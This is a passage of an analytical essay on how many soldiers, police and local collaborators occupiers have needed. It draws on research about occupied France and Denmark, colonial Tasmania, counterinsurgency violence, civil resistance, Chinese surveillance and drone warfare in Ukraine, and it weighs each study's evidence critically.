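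Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, found a bias in Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had already beaten and held firmly enough to exploit. Countries whose people fight hardest are less likely to fall, so they rarely appear in such a sample. Germany exploited France, but Britain might have been much harder to exploit, for the same reasons that made it hard to invade. The statistical studies of troop numbers have a similar gap, because they omit the wars that governments never started.

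Brooks also thought that Liberman's only case after 1945, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, was his weakest. A RAND study put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of the Soviet Union's national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of it going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at 17 billion dollars a year. East Europeans seldom went on strike, perhaps because of the subsidies or the Soviet troops. Those troops also faced NATO, so their number does not show how many Moscow needed to control the population.

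Brooks also argued that advanced economies have become less profitable to conquer, even without resistance. A conqueror can take machines home, but modern machines are worth little without the people trained to run them. Investors will not risk money on new ideas in a territory whose ruler may confiscate the returns. These claims are deductions, since nobody has conquered such an economy. Brooks credits Liberman with showing that resistance in modern states depends on circumstances.

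### Conquerors who wanted the land without its people

Some conquerors had no use for the inhabitants. A well-documented example is Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, where Britain founded a colony in 1803. Between 1817 and 1830 the number of colonists grew from about 2,000 to more than 20,000 as sheep farms spread over Aboriginal hunting grounds. Convicts from Britain worked on the farms, so the Aboriginal people could not put pressure on the colonists by refusing to work. They resisted by raiding farms and huts, and in November 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law against them.

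In October 1830 Arthur ordered about 2,200 men to form a line across the settled districts and drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. About a quarter of the men were soldiers, and the rest were convicts and settlers. In about seven weeks the line captured two people and killed two. Small armed parties did most of the killing in the war, often by attacking camps at night. The historian Nicholas Clements estimates in *The Black War* (2014) that about 600 Aboriginal people died in the fighting, while Lyndall Ryan puts the number nearer 900 in *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012). The war also killed more than 200 colonists.

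At the end of 1831 the last 26 members of two nations that had fought the colonists surrendered to George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had sent to negotiate with the help of Aboriginal guides. The colony sent most of the survivors from across the island to Flinders Island, where most of them died.

Planning ratios don't fit the Black War in Tasmania. At 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling a few hundred Aboriginal people would require fewer than ten soldiers, yet a line of 2,200 men could not find them. A garrison works among people who have to stay near their homes and fields, but the Aboriginal people knew the bush and could slip through the line at night. The conquest took far more men per inhabitant than any occupation in Edelstein's list. Governor Arthur could find those men because colonists already far outnumbered the Aboriginal people. Most of the men were not soldiers,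 and many were defending land they had taken for themselves.

The Tasmanian campaign also ended, because the colony did not have to govern the people it had removed. In Algeria, French settlers remained a minority among the people they had dispossessed, so France needed an army there for as long as it wanted to keep the land. Tasmania is an extreme case, since the island was small and its people had almost no allies or firearms. Conquerors of larger and better-armed populations could not count on settlers to displace them within a few years.

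### Killing in place of control

Governments have also killed civilians on a huge scale in territory they meant to keep governing. "Draining the Sea" (2004), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a major military threat to the government.

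They explained the pattern as a calculated strategy. Guerrillas are hard to find, but the villages that support them stay in one place and cannot defend themselves, so a government that cannot separate guerrillas from villagers may attack the villagers. Separating them usually takes garrisons, informers and a census, as it did in Algeria, so mass killing looks like a substitute for the manpower that control requires.

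The study supports this interpretation but does not test it directly, because Valentino and his colleagues did not measure whether the governments that killed were short of troops. The threshold also puts a government that killed 40,000 people in the same group as one that killed none. Researchers had to judge how much support the guerrillas had, and may have judged it higher where they knew the government had attacked civilians. The finding concerns when governments choose mass killing and does not show whether it works.

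Alexander Downes's "Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves" (2007) argues, using Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, that violence against a whole population can defeat guerrillas if the population and the territory are small and no outside power helps them. The British burned farms and moved civilians into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered, but Britain and its empire sent nearly 450,000 men over the course of the war, several times the number of Boers who fought, and needed tens of thousands just to guard lines of blockhouses. Even in a case that Downes considered effective, Britain used brutality in addition to a very large army.

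A conqueror that kills people also loses whatever it wanted from them. Nazi Germany planned to clear much of Eastern Europe for German settlers, and by early 1942 it had let about two million captured Soviet soldiers die of hunger, cold and disease. That year its war industry was short of workers, and it began deporting civilians from the same territories to work in Germany. Liberman, quoted in Times Higher Education, wrote that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians did. Part of the difference arose because Western economies were already more productive.

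## Records of collaboration and resistance under occupation

Germany exploited Western Europe with few police and administrators of its own, because most officials in the defeated countries stayed in their jobs. Under the armistice of June 1940, German troops occupied northern France and the Atlantic coast, while a French government based at Vichy ran the south. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *France*, the armistice required Vichy to cooperate with Germany.

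### Occupying France with French police

According to the historian Thomas Fontaine's *The services of German repression in Occupied France*, published by Chemins de mémoire, about 21,000 German officials and police worked specifically on keeping order in the occupied zone in March 1942, and their commanders often complained of staff shortages. The largest group was the military police, whose 6,000 men checked papers and supervised the French police. The secret field police, who investigated the Resistance, had 20 groups of about a hundred people, with no more than 45 police officers in each, so at most 900 detectives covered three-fifths of France. In 1942 Hitler transferred repression to the SIPO-SD, the Nazi security police that included the Gestapo. It never had more than 3,000 men in France, or about one for every 13,000 inhabitants.

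Even if the occupied zone had only 25 million inhabitants, 21,000 people amount to less than one per 1,000. The French police, about 100,000 strong across both zones according to Yad Vashem's *French Police*, came to roughly 2.5 per 1,000. Together they were far below the planning rule of 20 per 1,000. But these figures leave out the German army, which kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in France, mainly to guard against Britain, and anyone planning a revolt had to take them into account. France is therefore good evidence that daily government can require few foreigners, but weaker evidence that so few could have suppressed a revolt.

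The occupiers knew how much they depended on the French police. In July 1942 French police rounded up about 13,000 Jews in Paris, although some officers warned families beforehand. Carl Oberg, the SS officer in charge of German policing, did not want to lose French help, so that month he did not force Vichy's prime minister, Pierre Laval, to hand over assimilated French Jews. Yad Vashem records that the French police eventually stopped arresting Jews, which left the arrests to the Germans and a French fascist militia.

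Vichy also worked against Germany in some areas. French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and several dozen were executed, according to a Reviews in History article on a book by the historian Simon Kitson.

*Initial choices and conditions*, a study of the Netherlands, describes guidelines that the Dutch government adopted in 1937–38 for conduct under enemy occupation. They advised officials to stay in their posts if their work helped the population more than the enemy. This was hard to judge, since a clerk who kept the population register up to date helped people get rations but also helped the police find them.

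Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that French domestic politics and the international situation kept nationalism from producing wholesale resistance. A French patriot could think that working with Germany was France's best hope, especially with Philippe Pétain, the hero of the First World War battle of Verdun, leading the government.

A 2023 economics article tried to measure Pétain's influence, using the rotation of regiments through Verdun as a natural experiment. It found that towns whose regiments had served under him there later produced 7 per cent more active Nazi collaborators per head. *Heroes and villains* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes the dispute between the economists and their critics. Even if the estimate is right, a 7 per cent difference explains little of why some French people collaborated and most did not.

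### Denmark, where the government stayed in office

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but left its king, government, courts, army and police in place. A Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School records that the Germans set up no formal occupation authority and worked largely through their diplomatic mission. In 1941 Werner Best, then a senior German official in Paris, counted one German official for every 43,000 people in Denmark, 15,000 in France, 3,700 in Norway and 790 in Bohemia and Moravia. The Danish ratio implies about 90 officials for 3.8 million people, not counting soldiers.

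Germany gained a good deal from this arrangement. Denmark exported food and other goods, and *Danemark*, a German study, reports that high Danish unemployment helped Germany recruit around 100,000 workers there by October 1942. According to EHRI's *Danish Reports*, the limits of cooperation steadily widened as the war went on, and Danes accepted things they would have refused in 1940.

The arrangement broke down in August 1943, after strikes and unrest. Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage, and the government stepped down. Germany lost the politicians who had made the occupation look more legitimate, but it kept most of the administration because the civil service carried on. That October, German police tried to arrest Denmark's more than 7,000 Jews without Danish help. They caught fewer than 500, and most of the others escaped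 by boat to Sweden. The lack of Danish police is only part of the explanation, because warnings from within the German administration and Sweden's willingness to take in the refugees also helped.

In September 1944 the Germans, who no longer trusted the Danish police, dissolved the force and deported about 2,000 of its members. In a 1945 book about the seven months without police, the Danish lawyer Jørgen Trolle reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to around a hundred. Germany could tolerate that because it cared little about order in Denmark except around its bases. An occupier that wanted to run the country would have had to find thousands of police.

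Denmark also offers some evidence on whether unarmed refusal leads to massacre, as Arendt feared, or weakens the ruler, as Sharp hoped. When Copenhagen went on general strike in the summer of 1944, German forces surrounded the city, cut off water, gas and electricity, and killed about a hundred people. They then lifted the curfew and took a hated unit of Danish Nazis off the streets, and the strike ended. A few weeks later, in Warsaw, German forces answered an armed uprising by killing well over 100,000 civilians. The Poles were armed and the Danes mostly were not, but the Nazis also regarded Danes as a kindred race and Poles as an inferior one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of armed resistance from that of Nazi racial views.

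### The line across France

Resistance may have been lower in Denmark or southern France because local people governed, or Germany may have left local governments in place where it expected little trouble. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to separate these explanations with a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a boundary. They used the demarcation line between the German and Vichy zones. They reasoned that its exact course was locally arbitrary, so a village just north of it should have differed from one just south of it only in who governed.

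They counted acts of sabotage and armed attacks by the Resistance in 1,429 communes, the smallest French municipalities, and left out those the line crossed. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They argued that Germany had co-opted the groups to which it gave authority, so these groups had less reason to resist, and that violence was higher where excluded groups were strong.

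Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the line was not arbitrary. They explain in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, a short account of the project, that the Germans drew it partly to keep strategic railways in their own zone. Saboteurs attacked railways because German troops moved on them. Double-track railways, which carry much more traffic, were especially common on the German side, where the average commune within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line had about 1.2 kilometres of double track, compared with 0.5 on the Vichy side.

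Kocher and Monteiro reran the comparison with Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage counts, separating communes with a double-track railway from those without. The table gives the results for communes within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line. The numbers of communes and the averages in the last row are calculated from the averages that Kocher and Monteiro report.

| Communes | German zone | Acts of sabotage per commune | Vichy zone | Acts of sabotage per commune |
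|---|---|---|---|---|
| With double track | 53 | 2.81 | 18 | 2.61 |
| Without | 106 | 0.12 | 131 | 0.09 |
| All | 159 | 1.02 | 149 | 0.40 |

In the last row, sabotage is two and a half times as high under direct German rule as in the Vichy zone. But a third of the German-zone communes had a double-track railway, compared with an eighth of the Vichy ones. If the German zone had had the Vichy zone's share of railway communes, its average would have been 0.45, almost the same as the Vichy zone's.

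The reply weakens the original finding but doesn't prove that self-rule made no difference. The table covers only 71 railway communes, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Within 5 kilometres of the line, railway communes averaged 3.4 acts of sabotage on the German side and 2.3 on the Vichy side. Ferwerda and Miller expected more sabotage on the German side, but chance alone could easily produce this gap. Ferwerda and Miller defended their result in a working paper. Kocher and Monteiro also argue more generally that a natural experiment is only as good as the historical research into how the boundary came about.

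They have since built a larger database from about 160,000 file cards that French historians compiled after the war. A preliminary finding is that repression and resistance were both more intense where there were more political extremists of the left and right. This gives some support to the idea of co-optation, because Vichy had shut out the left.

Italy offers a similar comparison, because from 1943 Germany directly controlled border zones in the north-east while Mussolini's Fascists nominally ran the rest of the north. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) found harsher persecution and violence in the German-run zones than just across the boundary, and more support there for radical opposition parties after the war. Direct rule may have provoked resistance in those zones, but the findings are mainly about what the rulers did.

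### Control, information and violence

Local police gave Germany knowledge its soldiers lacked about who lived where and what they were doing. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of civil war around this kind of knowledge in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He assumed that most people put survival first and will cooperate with whichever side can protect and punish them.

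When an army stays in a village day and night, villagers can inform more safely because the rebels cannot easily take revenge. The army can then find out who is helping the rebels and use selective violence, which targets individuals for what they did. Villagers learn that they are safe if they stay away from the rebels, so more of them cooperate and the army's control becomes firmer. An army without this information can use only indiscriminate violence, which strikes people regardless of what they did. Obeying the army then no longer protects anyone, and people may be safer with the rebels, who can warn or hide them.

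Whether killings deter people from helping rebels depends heavily on the army's information. In a hypothetical village of 500 adults, 20 help the rebels and the army kills ten people. If it picks them at random, everyone faces the same 2 per cent risk of death, so helping the rebels adds nothing to the danger. If it relies on informers who are right half the time, five of the dead are helpers. A helper's risk is then 25 per cent and everyone else's is about 1 per cent, so the same number of killings gives people a reason to stop helping.

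Kalyvas used the same reasoning to predict that selective killing would be most common where one side is dominant but not fully in control. A side with complete control has few enemies left to kill, and where the two sides are equally strong, there are plenty of enemies but people are too afraid of revenge to name them.

He tested this in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece with about 45,000 people, during the last year of the German occupation. The Germans and their Greek auxiliaries were fighting a communist-led resistance. Using interviews, court records and archives, he reconstructed who controlled each of 61 villages over time and how roughly 725 civilians had died. About half the killings were selective, and these were concentrated where he had predicted. There was little selective killing in villages where the two sides were evenly matched.

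The evidence is unusually detailed, but it comes from one small region that Kalyvas knew well. He also had to classify control himself, decades later, and witnesses may have judged who controlled a village partly by who did the killing there. If so, the pattern would look clearer than it was.

His theory helps explain why an occupier needs people in so many places at once. A column that passes through a village once a month can kill people there, but nobody will tell its soldiers whom to kill. The garrisons, censuses and house numbers in Algeria were ways of getting those names.

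### Shelling in Chechnya

Jason Lyall found evidence against part of this argument in "Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?" (2009). Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery in Chechnya often shelled villages with no particular target. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random, because Russian doctrine called for fire at irregular intervals and some crews were drunk. He matched 159 shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and compared how insurgent attacks changed between the 90 days before the shelling and the 90 days after. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not provoke more attacks.

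Lyall's design is stronger than a comparison of whole wars, but it measures attacks near a village over three months. Attacks might fall because fighters moved away or waited, without anyone's loyalty changing. Kalyvas allowed that indiscriminate violence can work where the rebels are too weak to protect people, and Russia had roughly 80,000 troops among about a million Chechens in 2000. Because the shelling was added to those troops, its effects cannot show that artillery can replace a large garrison.

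Two studies found the opposite effect for American bombing in South Vietnam. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas found in 2011 that bombed hamlets became more likely to pass under communist control. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018) compared hamlets with nearly identical security scores that received different ratings because the American military's computer programme rounded the scores. Hamlets with the worse rating were bombed more, and Dell and Querubín found that the bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government. Indiscriminate violence therefore seems to reduce attacks in some wars and increase them in others. A plausible but unproven explanation is that rebels differ in their ability to offer protection.

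Lyall's "Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?" (2010) is more useful for judging the value of local help. It compares sweeps of Chechen villages by Russian soldiers with sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after the Chechen sweeps. Lyall suggested that Chechen soldiers, some of them former insurgents, could identify fighters through family and village ties and make more credible threats against people who protected them. The two forces may also have swept different kinds of village, which could explain some of the difference, although he matched the villages to reduce this problem.

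### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

An occupier may also face millions of unarmed people who refuse to cooperate. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent resistance in "Why Civil Resistance Works", a 2008 paper, and in a 2011 book of the same name. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their stated aims 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

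They attribute the difference largely to the number of participants. People can join a strike or a boycott without weapons, training or a willingness to kill, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a larger campaign, and may then refuse orders. In the 2008 article, nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected.

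That multiple is only a rough estimate because it comes from about a hundred nonviolent campaigns. Soldiers also change sides when they think the ruler is about to fall, so defection is partly a result of a campaign's success. Kuran's account of hidden preferences suggests that defection and success would reinforce each other.

Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns did far better than violent ones at removing governments, but only slightly better at ending occupations. This fits Sharp's concession that an occupier's enforcers have their base elsewhere. A ruler can also use foreign enforcers at home, as Bahrain's monarchy did in 2011. Well over 100,000 people protested in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens, but the police included many foreign recruits, Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the monarchy, and it survived. Chenoweth later listed Bahrain as an exception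 to the observation, often called a rule, that no government survives once 3.5 per cent of its population takes part in a mass protest.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent had succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent since 2010. Only about 8 per cent of violent campaigns had succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns were failing more often partly because they had shrunk, from an average peak of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. She also thought that organisers relied too much on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a ruler than strikes, and that governments had learned how to respond, partly through digital surveillance.

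Critics have mostly attacked the list of cases. Fabrice Lehoucq (2016) used the history of Central America to argue that the list omits nonviolent campaigns that failed early and left little trace. If 53 of 100 recorded campaigns succeeded and another 50 failed without being recorded, the true success rate would be 35 per cent, still above the 26 per cent for violent campaigns. Researchers have probably missed some failed violent groups too, which would lower that 26 per cent figure.

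Another objection is that many campaigns labeled "nonviolent" included riots, stone-throwing or attacks on police stations. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) documented this and found that such unarmed violence often accompanied successful moves to democracy. The campaigns may also differ in ways that nobody measured. People are more likely to march unarmed against a ruler they expect to hesitate before shooting, so some of the difference in success may come from the opponent rather than the method.

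### How much of the manpower was local

Local people supplied most of the security forces in several occupations and counterinsurgencies. The figures for Malaya count all regular troops as foreign and all police as local, although some battalions were Malay and some police officers were British. The figure for French police covers both the occupied and unoccupied zones, while the German figure covers only the occupied zone.

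| Case | Foreign | Local | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany in France, 1942 | 21,000 | 100,000 | 83% |
| United States and allies in Iraq, late 2007 | 185,000 | 360,000 | 66% |
| Britain in Malaya, early 1950s | 40,000 | 71,000 | 64% |
| France in Algeria, 1960 | 470,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

If the occupiers had needed the same total without local forces, Britain and the United States would have had to send nearly three times as many people, and Germany almost six times as many. By this measure, local people met about two-thirds of the need for manpower in Malaya and Iraq, and more in France. Lyall's 40 per cent figure suggests that this share understates how much occupiers relied on local people to find insurgents. The count also leaves out the clerks, mayors and railway workers whose ordinary work kept these countries running.

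The remaining third is harder to do without, because people who help an occupier need protection, as the first Sunni tribal alliances in Iraq did. The French police also served Germany while a German army was in the country. An occupier with no credible force of its own would probably find few helpers, so local recruits cannot entirely replace the foreign garrison.

Relying on local help also restricts what an occupier can do. Germany had to moderate some of its demands in France to keep the French police cooperating, and it lost the Danish government's cooperation when it demanded too much. An occupier can refuse to make concessions if it is willing to supply the manpower itself, as France did in Algeria after General Salan refused to give the auxiliaries ranks of their own.

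## Field evidence on machines replacing soldiers and police

An occupier that cannot recruit enough local people might make up the shortfall with machines. Armies have been replacing soldiers with vehicles since the First World War, and police forces now buy facial recognition software. Their experience shows which of an occupier's tasks machines now do and how many people still do the rest.

### Vehicles in place of infantry

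In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) compiled a list of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 to find out why governments had become less likely to win. Friedman later built his data on this list. Great powers beat insurgents in 81 per cent of their wars before the First World War and in 40 per cent afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80 to 33 per cent. Lyall and Wilson attributed the decline mostly to armies replacing infantry with vehicles.

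Before 1914 armies lived largely off the country they were fighting in. Soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole food from villagers, and so learned who lived in a place, who led it and who had quarrelled with whom. That knowledge helped them to punish selectively and to raise local forces. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and keeps its troops on large bases. Many of its soldiers drive or repair vehicles, so it has fewer infantry to send into the villages. Lyall and Wilson called the result "information starvation". An army that lacks local information falls back on indiscriminate violence, which can push people towards the rebels, as Kalyvas also argued.

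Lyall and Wilson sorted 167 wars between governments and rebels since 1918 into four groups, by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the government's whole army the year before the war. The least mechanised armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. The estimated chance of winning was about half as high for the most mechanised group as for the least. This link held after they allowed for the decade, the region, the terrain and foreign support for the rebels. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those that used fewer or none won 41 of 103. Foreign occupiers had a 59 per cent lower chance of winning than other governments.

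The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The margin of error for mechanisation runs from a 7 to an 89 per cent reduction since 1918, and from 3 to 116 per cent since 1945, although no probability can fall by more than 100 per cent. The index also counts tanks kept at home, so a country could score as highly mechanised and still fight insurgents on foot. The helicopter figures describe the war itself, but governments may send helicopters to wars they are already finding hard, just as they send more troops.

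Lyall and Wilson examined the mechanism directly by comparing two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and early 2004.

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296 | 1,690 |
| Inhabitants of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants | 3.1 | 5 |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
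| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 169 patrols came from a task force of 35,000 that included the 4th Division, so the contrast in patrols per soldier is greater than the table shows. Iraqis gave the 101st no tips in May 2003 and about 370 a week by January 2004. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, while the 4th had the highest known attack rate of any American division in Iraq. The Army's inspector general concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered.

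Other differences between the two areas could explain much of this. The 101st's area included Kurds, who welcomed the Americans and had 70,000 fighters of their own, while the 4th's included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region. Wilson had also been the 101st's chief planner, and the interviews and surveys covered only 25 soldiers and marines. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive. The 101st's success did not last after it went home. A much smaller force replaced it in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran police stations in Mosul and most of the city's police deserted.

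Later researchers disputed the claim that vehicles lead to more careless violence. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, argued that armour protects crews, giving them time to decide before they shoot. They compared monthly records of American battalions in each Iraqi district with records of civilian deaths. Between 2004 and 2008, mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, probably sparing hundreds of people, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*. *Force Mechanization and Violence against Civilians*, a 2023 study of conflicts between 1989 and 2016, found no link between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed by governments, but rebels killed more civilians where the government's army was more mechanised. This is consistent with a mechanised army fighting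 well but knowing too little about the villages to protect them.

These studies weaken Lyall and Wilson's claim that poor information leads to indiscriminate violence, but they mostly do not challenge the claim that mechanized forces collect less information. None measured how many soldiers an occupier needs. They suggest that vehicles are a poor substitute for soldiers when the work is talking to people.

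### Surveillance in China

Machines that collect information might do better. East Germany shows how much labor it took to watch a population when people did nearly all of the work. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers for 16.4 million people. That is 17 per 1,000 people, close to the rule of thumb for an entire occupying force, although the informers worked only part-time.

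China has gone further than any other state in giving the work of soldiers and police to machines, and its north-western region of Xinjiang comes closest to an occupation. China claims Xinjiang as its own territory, but many of the region's Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, resent Chinese rule. After attacks by Uyghur militants, the authorities combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and household visits in one system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform and found that the platform sent officers instructions to investigate particular people.

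Police recruitment rose at the same time. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security posts that Xinjiang advertised in the year from August 2016, many times the number in earlier years. Filling them all would have added about four security workers per 1,000 inhabitants. In a 2020 article in *The China Quarterly*, they reported that most of the new jobs were for assistant police, with good pay and low educational requirements, and that many went to Uyghurs and other minorities. China was therefore paying local people to help police the region, as well as buying cameras.

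The software also created work. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and put 706 in criminal detention. If two officers had needed half a day to find and question each person, that week's list would have occupied nearly 5,000 officers. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit and stay with minority families and note how they prayed and what they said. Human Rights Watch reported that from early 2018 the officials had to stay for at least five days every two months, which is equivalent to about 90,000 officials living in the homes permanently.

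China thus used surveillance in Xinjiang alongside a far larger number of enforcers. The software may still have saved labour, since nobody knows how many enforcers China would have needed to detain people on that scale without it. But Xinjiang isn't evidence that a government can control a hostile population with fewer people.

Xu Xu's "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021) studied the rest of China. Xu started from Kuran's observation that a ruler does not know who privately opposes him. Such a ruler has to keep everyone reasonably content by spending on public services. Once digital surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in counties that received new surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet received them. In the counties with the new systems, spending on public security and arrests of activists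 rose, and provision of public goods fell.

Xu's design assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed in similar ways, and security spending includes equipment as well as wages, so it does not show how many enforcers there were. Still, Xu's results give no sign that surveillance made repression cheaper for local governments, which seem to have used it to replace benefits with policing.

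*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that machines replace police. The researchers linked 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. Prefectures, the administrative level below a province, bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. They hired significantly fewer police a year after buying it, and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues reason that the software does some of the work of patrol officers but needs people to analyse its output.

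This is evidence about recruitment, not the size of the force. The average prefecture in the data hired 59 police a year. That is about 20,000 across all 344 prefectures, or around 1 per cent of a national force usually put at two million, so a drop in hiring would take many years to shrink the force much. The figures may also miss some of the assistant police, whom Chinese cities hire on separate contracts and who made up most of the recruits in Xinjiang.

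Beraja and colleagues also tested whether facial recognition prevents unrest. Because police buy the most where unrest is common, simply comparing places would mislead, so they used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which police can't control. When the weather favoured unrest, unrest rose less in places with more facial recognition. A stock of the technology one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by more than half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference.

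The weather was as good as random, but the amount of facial recognition a prefecture owned was not, and police with more of it may differ in other ways. Facial recognition bought by other government bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that prefectures with modern governments are just calmer. However, the estimates are not precise enough to show clearly that police purchases mattered more than the others. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, which people can give up more easily. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

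Police in China could also act on what the software found. When a camera recognised someone, a nearby officer could visit them that evening. An occupier with the cameras but not the officers would know who its opponents were but have nobody to send after them.

### Killing from a distance

Machines have replaced soldiers most completely in killing. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment in Ukraine. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has said that his units are about 2 per cent of the armed forces and inflict about a third of Russian losses. He has an interest in the claim. Many other Ukrainian units also fly drones, so the total share of soldiers working with drones is much higher than 2 per cent.

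A small attack drone usually has a crew of two to four people, who steer it, navigate and prepare it for flight. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones never reached their targets, so Ukraine uses up millions of them and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Much of the work has moved from the trenches to workshops and factories, where workers are safer and need less military training. Larger drones that stay in the air for long periods need many more people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator flying for 24 hours took 168 crew, mechanics and analysts. At that rate, keeping one over each of a hundred towns would have taken 16,800 people.

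Killing alone has not given anyone control of a population. From March 2025, Haiti's government used armed drones against the gangs that held most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Its police had about one officer per 1,000 inhabitants and could not retake the districts on foot. The drones killed hundreds of people, but UN officials estimated that summer that the gangs still controlled about 90 per cent of the capital. In September the Security Council approved a force of about 5,500 soldiers and police.

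However, drones can make a place impossible to live in. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had been hunting civilians along the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro around Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and that thousands had fled. It called the killings crimes against humanity. The drones emptied streets that Russian soldiers could not reach, although Russia did not control the people there. This result is more relevant than the one in Port-au-Prince to a conqueror that wants land without its people, as the colonists in Tasmania did.

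### Holding ground

Ground robots have lagged behind drones. In Ukraine they mostly carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, which saves soldiers from the most dangerous journeys. Some carry weapons. Late in 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said that one of its armed robots had held a position for about six weeks, with its crew servicing and reloading it roughly every two days. This was one position on a front of about 1,200 kilometres, and soldiers operated the robot from further back.

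The position also had no civilians in it, so the operators could treat anyone who approached as an enemy. A garrison in an occupied town has to let nearly everyone through, so armed robots would suit a forbidden zone like those in Algeria much better than a checkpoint on a market road.

Drones allow fewer soldiers to hold a line. Both armies in Ukraine have thinned out their infantry, because groups of soldiers attract attacks and drones can watch and strike in the gaps. But in 2025 Russian soldiers in twos and threes repeatedly walked through such gaps, notably around Pokrovsk, and Ukraine had to send infantry to clear them out of buildings. Ukraine also kept conscripting men throughout the year.

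Machines have obtained obedience at gunpoint. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, and that the surviving soldiers had surrendered to the machines. Drones then led the prisoners to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took charge of them. This resembles the instant obedience that Arendt thought a gun could produce, but the machines had to maintain it only during the walk.

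Israel's barrier around Gaza shows the risk of relying on machines to guard a border. The barrier, completed in 2021, had sensors, cameras and remotely operated guns along about 65 kilometres. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones and snipers to disable cameras, communications and guns, and broke through in dozens of places. Unlike the French on the Morice Line in Algeria, Israel had too few soldiers behind the barrier to stop the attackers, who killed about 1,200 people. The warning system and the guns failed together because their operators depended on the same towers and networks.

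### Policing and administration

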